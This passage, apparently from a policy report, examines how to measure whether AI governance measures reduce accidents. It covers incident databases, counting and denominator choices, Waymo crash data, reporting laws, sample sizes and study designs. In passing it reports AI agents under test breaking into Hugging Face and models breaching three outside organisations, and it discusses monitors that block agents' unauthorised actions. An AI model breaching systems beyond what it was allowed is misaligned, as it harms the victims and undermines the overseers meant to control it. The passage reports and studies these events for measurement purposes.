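To find out whether embedded evaluators prevented accidents, a researcher would need accident rates for companies with embedded evaluators and for comparable companies without them. For most AI products, the public accident counts come from news reports, and outsiders don't know how much the products are used.

### What the incident databases record

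The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public collection of cases in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The yearly total had stayed below 100 until 2022. Human editors review each submission, which makes the records more reliable but slower to appear. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically searches the news in many languages. The monitor found 435 incidents in January 2026 alone, more than AIID recorded in all of 2025.

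The two counts differ so much because they use different methods to find news stories. Neither is a random sample of accidents, and AIID leans towards English-language media and conspicuous cases. Assigning more reporters to AI would raise both counts even if the technology had become no more dangerous, so the rise in both is weaker evidence of growing danger than it seems. A chatbot that gave thousands of people slightly worse medical advice might never appear in either count.

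AIID's editors also keep adding incidents from earlier years. A researcher who counted soon after a law took effect would miss some recent incidents, so the law would look more effective than it was.

In a survey of business leaders by Stanford and McKinsey, the share of organisations reporting any AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, but among those that had incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%. The survey avoids relying on news coverage but is limited to what managers know about their own firms and will admit.

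Company filings appear to capture few AI incidents, even though listed companies have to tell investors about important events. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) matched 307 AIID incidents to 21 companies listed in the US and read what each company filed over the next 12 months. Four incidents appeared in the filings, and for three more the company disclosed a related legal consequence. Together, these seven make up 2.3% of the incidents (95% interval 0.9% to 4.6%). The filings contained generic warnings about AI risk for 278 incidents, but only 84 of those warnings matched both the technology and the harm.

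The disclosed cases mostly involved large financial losses or legal proceedings. Zillow, a property company, reported an effect of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million for its self-driving subsidiary, Cruise. Chincholikar and Chawla found no sign that companies disclosed severe incidents more often than less severe ones, though seven disclosures are too few to tell. They stress that the companies may have had no legal duty to disclose the other incidents.

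Their matching exposed another problem with comparing companies. Of the 1,389 incident records they started with, 398 named no particular firm and another 400 named organisations they couldn't identify with enough confidence. So in more than half of the incidents, a researcher couldn't tell whether the company responsible had adopted a given safety measure. Alphabet and Meta accounted for 167 of the 307 incidents that did match.

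### What counts as one accident?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. This could be counted as one accident, because there was one victim and one test, or as 700, one for each agent that took part.

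The choice of counting rule could decide the result of an evaluation. Suppose a company has one such breach this year involving 700 agents, then adopts a new safeguard and has another involving 70. Accidents fall by 90% if researchers count agents, but don't fall at all if they count breaches. To measure accidents, it is probably better to count one event per victim and record the number of agents separately as a sign of severity. Researchers should choose the rule before they see the data.

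Later that July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. This raises the same question, because the breaches could count as three accidents or as one faulty testing setup. The first of these tests ran in April, but a count made in June would have missed all the breaches because Anthropic had not yet disclosed them. Whoever does the counting also has to decide whether accidents during testing belong in the same total as accidents during customer use. If they do, the measure of exposure has to include hours of testing too.

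A total that combines very different events is hard to use even if everyone agrees on how to count them. Two of the AI Incident Database's examples are a camera that mistook the text on a pedestrian's shirt for a licence plate and a companion chatbot that allegedly influenced a teenager towards suicide. No single safety rule is likely to prevent both. An evaluation of a chatbot rule should exclude camera incidents, which makes the count more meaningful but much smaller.

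### Accidents per what?

*The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) argues that missing exposure data is the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field. Without data on how much people used AI, the 55% rise in AIID's count could mean that incidents per use rose or fell. If people used AI twice as much in 2025 as in 2024, incidents per use fell by about 22%, but if they used it only 20% more, incidents per use rose by about 30%. Developers could work out much of the exposure data from their own records, but they don't have to publish it.

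For some harms, it isn't clear what to measure. Exposure to deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings or images, could mean the number of files people create or the number of people who see them. In hiring, nobody knows how many decisions AI influences, which is the number that matters. Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of the largest American companies use software to track applicants, but this doesn't show how many decisions AI influences.

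Santoro suggests three denominators for AI in health care. A hospital could count every output of a model, every decision in which a clinician responds to an AI recommendation, or every patient encounter in which an AI system is active. Outputs are very numerous, and most operate in the background. Decisions are closer to the point where AI affects care, but most electronic health records don't flag them. Encounters are the easiest to estimate, but counting them gives a trivial use of AI the same weight as a decisive one.

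The choice of denominator can reverse the apparent effect of a rule. Suppose a new safety rule leads a hospital to switch off half of its AI alerts, and harmful errors fall from ten a year to eight. If the number of patient encounters stays the same, errors per encounter fall by 20%, but errors per alert rise by 60%, because the hospital has 80% of the errors and 50% of the alerts. Patients are better off, so the encounter is the right denominator here. In general, the denominator should be something that the rule doesn't change.

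### Self-driving cars

Santoro underestimates the denominator problem for autonomous vehicles, at least in the US, by treating them as the one area of AI where it largely doesn't exist. Since 2021 the federal road safety regulator has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving, but no national rule requires them to report how far their cars drive. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, because it publishes its mileage voluntarily.

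In its September 2026 update, Waymo compared over 270 million driverless miles with human driving in the same five urban areas and found 82% fewer crashes with injuries and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) gives injury crash rates of 0.67 per million miles for Waymo and 3.77 for human drivers. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that Waymo had 55 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had, which implies about three instead of 58.

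Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, studied earlier driving, from 2021 to 2024, and tried to make the two sets of crash reports comparable. Companies had to report any contact, while human drivers don't report many of their crashes. The researchers removed duplicates and events such as running over small debris, then read the descriptions of 736 crashes across all companies. They judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported only 22% of these to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the resulting rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for driverless Waymo cars and 4.06 for human drivers.

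| Study | Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, to June 2026 | Any injury | 182 | 1,023 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Teoh and colleagues | Reportable to police | 64 | 203 | 68% | 60–76% |

The counts are calculated from the published rates and reductions, and the intervals assume the human rate is known exactly. Three serious crashes give a fairly narrow interval only because the difference is so large.

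The intervals account for chance but not for the choices behind the comparison. For example, Waymo adjusts the human injury rate upward because the regulator estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction 74%, which is outside the interval. The correction is reasonable, but the true share may differ between cities. Teoh and colleagues used their own judgment to decide which crashes people would report. They would have had to miss more than two such crashes for each one they counted for Waymo's rate to match the human one, so their conclusion is safe, but a much smaller error could erase an effect of 10%.

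Results for single cities are less stable. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that the IIHS researchers found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, and slightly more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's data to March 2026 show a larger reduction in San Francisco than in Phoenix, with 90% and 72% fewer injury crashes respectively. The two analyses cover different years and types of crash, which may explain some of the difference. Waymo also adjusts the human crash rate to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, whereas the IIHS researchers used the whole urban area.

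Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the human drivers Waymo is compared with include distracted people in old cars, so the comparison may mostly show that automatic braking works. Insurance data partly address this objection. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of injury claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which claims were 92% lower than for drivers in general and 90% lower than for drivers of the newest cars.

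All of these studies compare a machine with human drivers, so they don't measure the effect of any law. To evaluate a safety rule for self-driving cars, researchers would need mileage from several companies, including some that the rule didn't cover. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS's president says the current data system can't support continuous monitoring of a large expansion. Reading every crash description by hand won't remain practical either.

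Researchers can partly work around missing mileage by comparing the mix of crash types. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does this for driverless and human-driven cars. The comparison covers every company that files reports, but it can't give a crash rate. The same method could help evaluate a rule aimed at one kind of accident. Suppose a company's chatbots have 100 recorded medical incidents and 100 others in the year before a rule on medical advice, and 160 medical incidents and 200 others in the year after. Both counts rose, but medical incidents fell by 20% relative to the others. If use and news coverage grew equally for both kinds, and the rule affected only medical advice, the rate ratio for medical incidents is 0.8.

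### When a law changes the reporting

A law that requires companies to report accidents can reduce AI accidents and still increase the number recorded. The ratio of recorded accident rates after and before the law equals the true ratio multiplied by the factor by which the recorded share of accidents changes. Suppose 1,000 accidents happen in the year before the law and 100 are recorded. In the year after, companies are more careful and have 800 accidents, but 240 are recorded because of the reporting requirement. Actual accidents fall by 20%, while recorded accidents rise by 140%.

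Looser reporting rules have the opposite effect. In June 2025 the American regulator raised its threshold for reporting self-driving crashes closer to the usual threshold for reporting crashes to police. Teoh and colleagues had judged that only about a fifth of the earlier crashes might have been reportable to police. If the new threshold had matched their judgment exactly, the number of reports would have fallen by almost four fifths without any change in safety. That drop would have made any other safety rule that started that month appear highly effective.

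Several new reporting duties will affect AI incident counts over the next two years. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents since 1 January 2026. Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours.

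Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants, to report serious incidents. Santoro expected this to start in August 2026. But the Digital Omnibus, which came into force in July, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so its reporting seems to be postponed in practice too. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since August 2025.

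These duties should produce better counts than news reports do, but researchers may not be able to use those counts. California will publish a yearly summary without company names, so nobody outside the government could use it to compare companies that adopted a measure with those that didn't. The duties also cover only incidents and not how much people use each system. The US still has no national AI incident database. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) describes a campaign for one by the Future Society, a non-profit.

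The best protection against reporting bias is to start incident reporting well before introducing the policy that researchers want to evaluate. For example, a government could require incident reports for two years before making audits compulsory. Researchers can also count only harms that are hard to hide, as Christensen and colleagues did with serious injuries in mines.

If there are two separate lists of accidents, their overlap gives a rough estimate of how many accidents are on neither. Suppose a regulator receives 100 reports and a news database has 60 incidents, 20 of which are also among the reports. The regulator has received reports of a third of the incidents in the news. If it receives reports of a third of all incidents, there were about 300. This assumes that an incident in the news is no more likely than any other to reach the regulator. But severe accidents probably reach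 both lists more often, so 300 would be too low. The estimate could still show whether reporting had improved if this bias stayed about the same from year to year.

### How many accidents would a study need?

Researchers can work out roughly how many accidents they need before they start. Suppose a measure covers half of all exposure and the true rate ratio is r. By convention, a study should have a power of 80%, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If accidents occur independently, the number expected in the comparison group has to be about:

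E₀ = 7.84 × (1 + 1/r) / (ln r)²

With E₀ accidents in one group and rE₀ in the other, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is √(1/E₀ + 1/(rE₀)). To reach 80% power, the true effect, ln r, has to be 2.8 standard errors from zero, with 1.96 coming from the 95% interval and 0.84 from the power. Squaring 2.8 gives 7.84.

| True reduction | Accidents in the comparison group | Accidents in both groups | Both groups, with clustering |
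|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49 | 73 | about 210 |
| 30% | 150 | 254 | about 710 |
| 20% | 354 | 638 | about 1,800 |
| 10% | 1,491 | 2,833 | about 7,900 |

Detecting an effect as large as Waymo's 82% would take only about 20 crashes in two equal groups, but most measured effects of governance are much closer to the bottom row. At AIID's 2025 pace, collecting the 638 incidents needed to detect a 20% reduction would take about 21 months, and collecting enough to detect a 10% reduction would take nearly eight years. Even these estimates assume that every incident in the database is relevant, that the measure covers half of the exposure, and that researchers know which half.

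These figures are for comparing two groups after the measure starts, which works only if the groups would otherwise have had the same accident rate. Difference-in-differences doesn't need that assumption, but it requires estimating four rates instead of two, because each group is measured both before and after. If exposure is equal across all four, detecting a 20% reduction would take about 2,500 accidents in total.

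A bigger comparison group makes an estimate more precise only up to a point. Waymo explains that once the human benchmark covers more than 100 million miles, adding more human driving hardly narrows the confidence interval, because the remaining uncertainty comes from Waymo's own crashes. Similarly, a study of a measure that few companies adopt would need at least 157 accidents at those companies to detect a 20% reduction, however many other companies it used for comparison.

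The last column of the table allows for accidents that share a cause. One faulty version of a model can cause many accidents, which provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. If accidents come in clusters of m, and the correlation within a cluster is ρ, the required number increases by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The table assumes clusters of ten and a correlation of 0.2, which gives a factor of 2.8. For the 700 agents at Hugging Face, even a correlation of 0.05 would give a factor of about 36, so the 700 would count as about 19 independent events. If the agents all acted for the same reason, they would count as one event. Because of clustering, more accidents per company also can't make up for having only a few companies to compare.

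### Near misses and other surrogates

The worst accidents are too rare for any of these calculations, so researchers often measure a surrogate outcome, a frequent event that stands in for the rare harm. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), the company's study of its early driving, notes that minor collisions are much more common than severe ones, so researchers can draw statistical conclusions about them from fewer miles.

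Counting less serious crashes too can greatly reduce the miles needed to measure an effect. Suppose a self-driving company wanted to show that its cars had 20% fewer crashes than human drivers, using Waymo's human rates as the benchmark. It would need about 52 million miles if it counted all injury crashes, but about 920 million if it counted only serious ones. Waymo adds about 50 million miles a quarter, so at that pace the first would take about one quarter and the second about four and a half years. According to Clubic, Waymo still doesn't have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

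Driving is also one of the few areas of AI where researchers can check a surrogate against the more serious outcome. The reduction was 68% for crashes that people would report to the police, 82% for injury crashes and 95% for serious ones. The studies differ in method, but the pattern suggests that measuring the benefit by minor crashes would understate it. One reason may be that many minor crashes are other drivers' fault. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often.

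For AI systems in general, the most obvious surrogate is the near miss, an event that could have caused harm but didn't. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws lessons from nine safety-critical cases and includes near-miss reporting among the choices a government has to make. Near misses are useful for learning what goes wrong, but the number that companies report is a poor measure of safety. Employees who expect blame will keep quiet, so a company that becomes more open about mistakes may report more near misses even as fewer occur.

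The White House accord would run into this problem immediately, because one of its layers is monitoring of models, and better monitoring finds more near misses. An evaluator who counted them would conclude that the accord had made AI more dangerous. A better method would be for outsiders to run the same tests on every company's models before and after the accord and count the failures. But then companies might train their models to pass those tests without making them safer in other situations.

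Surrogates are least reliable for catastrophes. A catastrophe usually requires both an initial failure and the failure of the remaining safeguards, so its probability depends on how often each happens. Suppose a company has 1,000 serious failures a year, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting past every remaining safeguard. The annual risk of catastrophe is about 1%. A new monitoring system halves the failures to 500, but employees trust it and check less carefully, so the chance that a failure gets through rises to 3 in 100,000. The annual risk rises to 1.5% even though near misses have halved. The company could easily go decades without a catastrophe under either system, so counting catastrophes is unlikely to reveal the increase.

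A surrogate can also mislead because its causes differ from those of the catastrophe. If a fifth of the catastrophic risk comes from the kind of failure a company counts, eliminating half of those failures reduces the total risk by only 10%. The same doubt applies to Hausman's finding about unplanned power changes at nuclear plants.

Breaches by AI agents are probably a better guide to catastrophic loss of control than chatbots' factual errors, because an agent that breaks into another company has already got past some of its developer's safeguards. But only a few breaches are known. A study of factual errors would have millions of events to count, but they would be much less relevant. In medicine, researchers can test whether improving a surrogate, such as blood pressure, also prevents deaths. Nobody can do this for AI catastrophes, because none has happened. Even with a precise estimate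 of how much a governance measure reduces near misses, experts would still have to judge its effect on catastrophes.

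## What comparisons could isolate the effect of an AI governance measure?

To isolate the effect of an AI governance measure, researchers would need to compare accident rates among the companies, places or users it covers with rates in a group it doesn't reach. The comparison works only if both groups' rates would have changed in the same way without the measure. Such a group is hard to find for most AI measures, and even a perfect count of AI accidents could not replace it. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much any AI law reduced harm, though a recent working paper could be easy to miss.

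| Measure | Units compared | Outcome | Likeliest reason for failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws on companion chatbots | US states with and without a law | Hospital visits for self-harm by teenagers | Too few states, and chatbots play a part in too few visits |
| Revenue or computing threshold in a law on advanced AI | Developers or models just above and just below the line | Serious incidents per hour of use | Hardly any developers near the line |
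| New York City's law on hiring algorithms | Employers in the city and in nearby cities | Gap in callbacks between equally qualified applicants | Few employers comply |
| Random inspections under the same law | Employers that a lottery picks and others on the same list | Gap in the software's scores for test applications | Employers share the same software |
| Illinois's rules on telling employees about AI, with staggered start dates | Employers with early and late dates | Discrimination complaints per employee | Notices lead to more complaints |
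| Monitoring promised in the White House accord, introduced in stages | A developer's customers with early and late access | Harmful actions by AI agents | Better monitoring finds more incidents |

### States that act at different times

US states adopt AI laws at different times, so a difference-in-differences comparison could estimate a law's effect, but only if the law changes something inside its own state and doesn't affect other states. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2025) tracks more than 160 state AI laws and sorts them by effective date.

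California has regulated developers of the most advanced models since January 2026. If a developer tests its model more carefully because of the law, people in Ohio get the safer model too. Suppose the law cuts the accident rate nationwide from 10 to 8 per million hours of use. The ratio of the new rate to the old one is then 0.8 in both states, and dividing one state's ratio by the other's gives 1. A study using this comparison would find no effect, even though the law prevented a fifth of accidents. More data would narrow the confidence interval but would not correct the error.

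New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, won't help much in isolating the effect of a governance measure. Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* calls the differences from California's law modest. New York can fine a company up to $3 million for a repeat violation, while California's limit is $1 million. A large developer wouldn't train a separate model for one state because of either fine.

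Laws on companion chatbots, which people use as friends or partners, are more promising. According to Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026), state legislators introduced more than 100 bills on them this year and enacted 14. Most build on 2025 laws in California and New York that require companies to warn users that the chatbot isn't human and to provide some protection against self-harm. A company can limit a warning to users in Washington, so users in Idaho could still serve as a comparison group.

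Hospital visits for self-harm by teenagers are the obvious outcome to compare, since they occur in every state and don't depend on news coverage. But if chatbots contributed to 2% of these visits and the laws prevented half of that 2%, total visits would fall by only 1%.

Gun laws show how hard it is to detect such a small effect, even with excellent data. In *Evaluating Methods to Estimate the Effect of State Laws on Firearm Deaths*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Schell, Griffin and Morral (2018) tested the usual statistical methods on imaginary laws. They took each state's actual gun deaths from 1979 to 2014, picked 3, 15 or 35 states at random, and gave each one a law with a random starting date. The law either had no effect or changed deaths in those states by about 3%, up or down, which would be 1,000 deaths a year if the whole country had the law. The effect arrived either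 at once or over five years. They ran 5,000 simulations for each of the 18 combinations of number of states, effect and timing.

Most methods detected the effect only about 10% of the time. Several also found a significant effect in about half of the simulations where the law had no effect, ten times the intended rate of 5%. One reason is that a state's gun deaths this year are usually close to last year's, so 30 years of data contain much less information than 30 independent observations. The standard corrections often failed to fix this problem and sometimes made it worse.

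The best method predicted each year's deaths from the year before and tested for a change as the law took effect. It found an effect when there was none about 3% of the time and, in the most favourable conditions, detected the real effect half the time. But when only three states had the law and its effect took five years to build up, 18% of the statistically significant results had the wrong sign, so a law that reduced deaths could appear to increase them. With other methods, the figure was as high as 37%.

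Schell and colleagues advise researchers not to test for significance until about 20 states have a law. This year's companion chatbot laws and the 2025 laws in California and New York together cover at most 16 states. The laws also differ. Washington's requires chatbots to respond to users who express thoughts of self-harm, while Georgia's also covers chatbots embedded in other platforms, as the advocacy group Engine explains in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026).

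Even the best method needs the right start date for a law, because moving that date by one year can produce a very different estimate. A chatbot company might change its product when a governor signs the law, when the law takes effect, or when someone first sues.

With fewer states, Schell and colleagues recommend Bayesian methods, which estimate a range of plausible effects instead of testing for statistical significance. These methods represent the uncertainty better, but they can't make up for missing data. If only one or two states had a law, the estimate would be roughly whatever the researcher had assumed at the start.

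Researchers can learn something from state laws if they have decades of data from many states. RAND later applied the improved methods to real gun laws, and *Firearm Use and Storage Restrictions Associated with Reduction in Firearm Deaths* (2020) reports the strongest association for laws meant to keep guns away from children. *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* (Schell, Smart and colleagues, 2024) still described the effects of many gun policies as uncertain.

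Estimates of a policy's effect can depend on which model researchers choose. *Justify your model*, by Schell, Morral and colleagues, lists seven estimates of how laws that let people carry guns affect murder. The studies used similar or identical data, but their rate ratios range from 0.95 to 1.07. One has a 95% interval of 0.99 to 1.00 and another 1.03 to 1.09, so choosing a different model changed the estimate by more than either interval allows. An AI study with a few years of incident reports would face the same choices with far less data.

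### Companies on either side of a line

Many AI rules apply only above a threshold. Lawmakers in California and Illinois have used annual revenue of $500 million to separate large developers from small ones, and the EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Researchers can evaluate such rules with regression discontinuity, the method Johnson used for OSHA's press releases. A company with revenue of $510 million is probably much like one with $490 million, except that the rule covers only the first. Researchers estimate how accident rates vary with revenue on each side of the threshold, then measure the jump at the threshold.

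Comparing companies just above and just below a rule's $500 million revenue threshold requires many companies near that threshold. A company with $50 million in revenue and one with $20 billion differ in products, customers and staff, so neither can stand in for companies near $500 million. If one developer has revenue of $450 million, another has $600 million, and the larger has 30% fewer accidents, the rule or any other difference between the two could explain the gap. Including developers further from the threshold adds data but makes the comparison less fair.

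Companies can also choose which side of the computing limit they are on. A developer might stop training a model just short of it, and the most cautious or most evasive developers may be the most likely to do so. Researchers usually check for this by looking for an unusual cluster of cases just below the limit, as Johnson did with fines, but no such cluster would be visible with only a handful of developers.

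A computing threshold gives researchers more units to compare, because a developer may train several models a year. But a developer that has to write safety procedures for its largest model will probably apply many of them to its smaller ones. Accident rates would then show no jump at the threshold, even if the procedures prevented many accidents.

The method would suit rules that applied only to AI-using organisations with at least, say, 50 employees, because thousands of employers are near that size. Illinois's new rules on AI in employment have no such threshold, since they cover employers with as few as one employee in the state (National Law Review, *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions*, 2026).

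### New York City's hiring algorithms

Rules for users of AI may also outlast state rules for developers. Sheppard's *The Machine Learning Curve* (2026) describes a draft federal bill that would bar states for three years from specifically regulating AI model development. If Congress passed it, many comparisons between developers under different state laws would no longer be possible, but laws on how employers use AI might remain in force.

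New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers employers that rely mainly on software to decide whom to hire or promote. They must have an independent auditor test the software for racial and sex bias every year, post a summary of the results, and tell candidates that they use the software. The auditor calculates each group's impact ratio by dividing the rate at which the software selects that group by the highest rate for any group. A ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination, but the law doesn't forbid it.

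For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers a few months after the law took effect. They found 14 audit reports and 12 notices among the 267 employers with open jobs in the city. A year later, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) found only 44 public reports, covering 116 audits.

The 95% of employers without a public report did not necessarily break the law. Employers decide whether their software plays a large enough part in hiring to be covered, and nobody outside the company can check. When the researchers contacted employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said that the law didn't apply to them. An employer with no public report may not use such software at all, or it may have paid for an audit and kept the result private. *Null Compliance* takes its title from the fact that researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

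The New York State Comptroller found that the agency in charge of New York City's AI hiring law had done little to detect violations. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the Comptroller's review, which covered July 2023 to June 2025. When auditors called the city's hotline about hiring software, 75% of their calls never reached the agency. The agency had reviewed 32 employers' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. The agency had an arrangement for technical help from the city's technology office, according to Washington Legal Foundation (2026), but the Comptroller found that it hadn't asked for any when assessing potential violations.

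Non-compliance makes the effect of a law look small. Suppose an audit reduces discrimination by 20% at employers that comply, and 5% of employers comply because of the law. Discrimination across all employers then falls by only 1%, one-twentieth of the reduction under full compliance. Researchers would need about 400 times as many observations to detect it, because the required sample size grows with the inverse square of the effect size.

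The usual correction, dividing by the share of employers that complied, gives back the 20%. But suppose another 15% of employers repaired or dropped their software because of the law and posted nothing. Then a fifth of employers would have changed something, the average effect at those employers would be 5%, and the usual correction would exaggerate it fourfold. One employer did tell the researchers that it used such software elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City.

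Official records could mislead researchers in the other direction. If each of the 17 problems concerned a different employer, at most 15 of the 32 employers complied, but a researcher relying on the agency would have counted 31 as compliant. A 20% effect at the 15 would then look like about 10% when averaged across the 31.

The published audits are also no use for measuring discrimination, because they probably understate how common biased hiring software is in New York. Of the 386 impact ratios that the researchers collected, only nine were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level, and some said they had clients who paid for an audit but didn't post it.

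A better test would be to send employers pairs of fictitious applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent race or sex, and compare callback rates. The same test in Newark or Philadelphia would provide a comparison. Researchers can no longer run it for the years before July 2023, but they could still study the recent change in enforcement. The law firm WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that a new commissioner has become more aggressive this year and that the mayor has expanded the agency's budget, staff and technical capabilities. If this leads employers in the city to start complying, researchers could estimate the effect of enforcing the law, as long as they start collecting data before most employers have reacted.

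### Inspections by lottery

The agency could make a much better study possible by choosing at random which employers to investigate first. It can't investigate them all at once, so a lottery would be fair and add little burden. OSHA's random inspections worked this way.

Suppose the agency lists 1,000 large employers that seem to use hiring software and draws 500 for investigation this year. Researchers should compare all 500 with the other 500, including employers that turn out to use no such software and those that drop it after the first letter. Leaving these out would reintroduce self-selection, because employers that drop their software are probably not a random group.

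Measuring an effect on callbacks requires a very large sample, even with a lottery. Suppose employers call back 25% of white applicants and 23% of equally qualified Black applicants, and an investigation halves the gap from 2 percentage points to 1. Researchers would need about 230,000 fictitious applications to have an 80% chance of detecting this change, because it is small relative to the random variation in callbacks.

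Testing the software would require far fewer employers. After the Comptroller's review, the agency agreed to make more use of demonstrations of hiring tools where appropriate. It could run the same few hundred test applications through each employer's software and record the gap in scores. Software usually gives the same application the same score each time, so chance matters much less. However, the score is only a surrogate for the hiring decision, since a manager may ignore it, and the agency would also have to test the software of employers that the lottery hadn't picked.

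Shared software is a harder problem because most employers lease their hiring tools from vendors. Some of the 18 reports in *Null Compliance* were duplicates from employers with the same vendor. If an investigation leads a vendor to repair its tool, its customers in the comparison group get the repaired version too, just as people in Ohio get the model that a developer improved for California. The lottery could select vendors instead, along with all their customers, but there are far fewer vendors than employers.

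### Starting a rule in stages

A government can also randomly choose who must follow a rule first. Since January 2026, Illinois employers have had to tell employees when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and discipline, but the state still has to settle the details of these notices. It could require the full notice from a randomly chosen half of employers in the first year and from the rest in the second. This delay would be easier to defend than a permanent exemption because every employer would eventually have to follow the rule.

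An employer with a late compliance date may prepare early, especially if it buys its software and legal advice from the same firms as everyone else. The comparison group would then improve too, and the study would understate the effect. Complaints are also a poor outcome measure for this rule, because an employee may complain only once she learns that software rejected her for promotion. Promotion and dismissal rates by race and sex, taken from payroll records, would avoid that problem.

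Illinois also made it a civil rights violation to use AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment, and that ban already applies to everyone. Staggering the notices would therefore measure only the effect of adding them to the ban.

### Starting a safeguard in stages

Technology companies often introduce a product in one country before another, which can give outside researchers a natural experiment. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026) used one at the petition website Change.org in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*. In October 2023 the site gave everyone in the United States, Britain and Canada a tool that drafts petitions with AI, and Australians got it eleven weeks later.

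The researchers collected 1.5 million petitions and used difference-in-differences, with Australia, which had no access to the AI writing tool, as the untreated group. To avoid self-selection, they compared countries by access to the tool rather than petitions by whether the tool was used. They estimated that AI wrote more than half of the petitions where the tool was available, so dilution was a much smaller problem than it would be in New York City.

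The tool clearly changed what people published. The median petition became 54 words (49%) longer, and petitions became 23% more similar to each other. Independent raters found the writing better and more persuasive on average. But the share of petitions that received a comment within 30 days changed by −2.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −6.4 to +1.3. Only about 35% of petitions ever get a comment, so the interval rules out a relative improvement much larger than 4%, which is evidence that the tool didn't help.

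An evaluation of an AI safeguard could go wrong if it measured only outputs, such as longer safety reports. Corpus and colleagues avoided this mistake by registering in advance a main outcome that the tool was supposed to improve.

Their main weakness is that they had data on hundreds of thousands of petitions but only four countries. Australia, for example, held a national referendum in October 2023, which could have affected what Australians signed and discussed. A second analysis that added New Zealand and India gave consistent results, which makes an explanation specific to Australia less likely.

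Change.org could have made a better comparison itself. It tested versions of the tool on some of its users for 26 weeks before the launch, but the researchers had to exclude that period because they didn't know who had access. A company that assigns access at random and records who gets it can compare thousands of individual users without assuming that two countries would have followed the same trend.

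*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) contains 33 guidelines for trials that give some people access to AI and others none. They don't cover trials of governance measures, but those trials can have many of the same problems. People in the comparison group may use AI anyway, colleagues in different groups may influence each other, and the developer may update the model during the trial. The guidelines recommend randomly assigning whole teams or classes where people influence each other, checking who actually uses the AI, and keeping the model version fixed. A company that can't delay an update for a trial should at least give it to both groups on the same day.

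The guidelines also require a p-value below 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, for new causal claims. A simple comparison of two equal groups would then need about 1,080 accidents, instead of 638, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction. With only 638, it would miss the effect half the time. The stricter standard makes sense for a surprising scientific claim, but when a safeguard is cheap and can be withdrawn later, missing a real benefit could be worse than adopting a safeguard that doesn't work.

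Some measures can't start in stages inside a company. A board committee oversees the whole company from its first meeting, and a public-benefit structure also covers the whole company from the start, so neither leaves out any customers or products.

### The most feasible study

The White House accord's promise to monitor models in use is probably the easiest AI governance measure to test. Suppose a developer has built a monitor that stops its AI agents from taking actions a customer hasn't authorised, such as deleting files or sending data to an outside system. The developer could switch the monitor on for a randomly chosen half of its business customers, then for the rest eight weeks later. It would randomise by business rather than by employee because colleagues often share files and agents.

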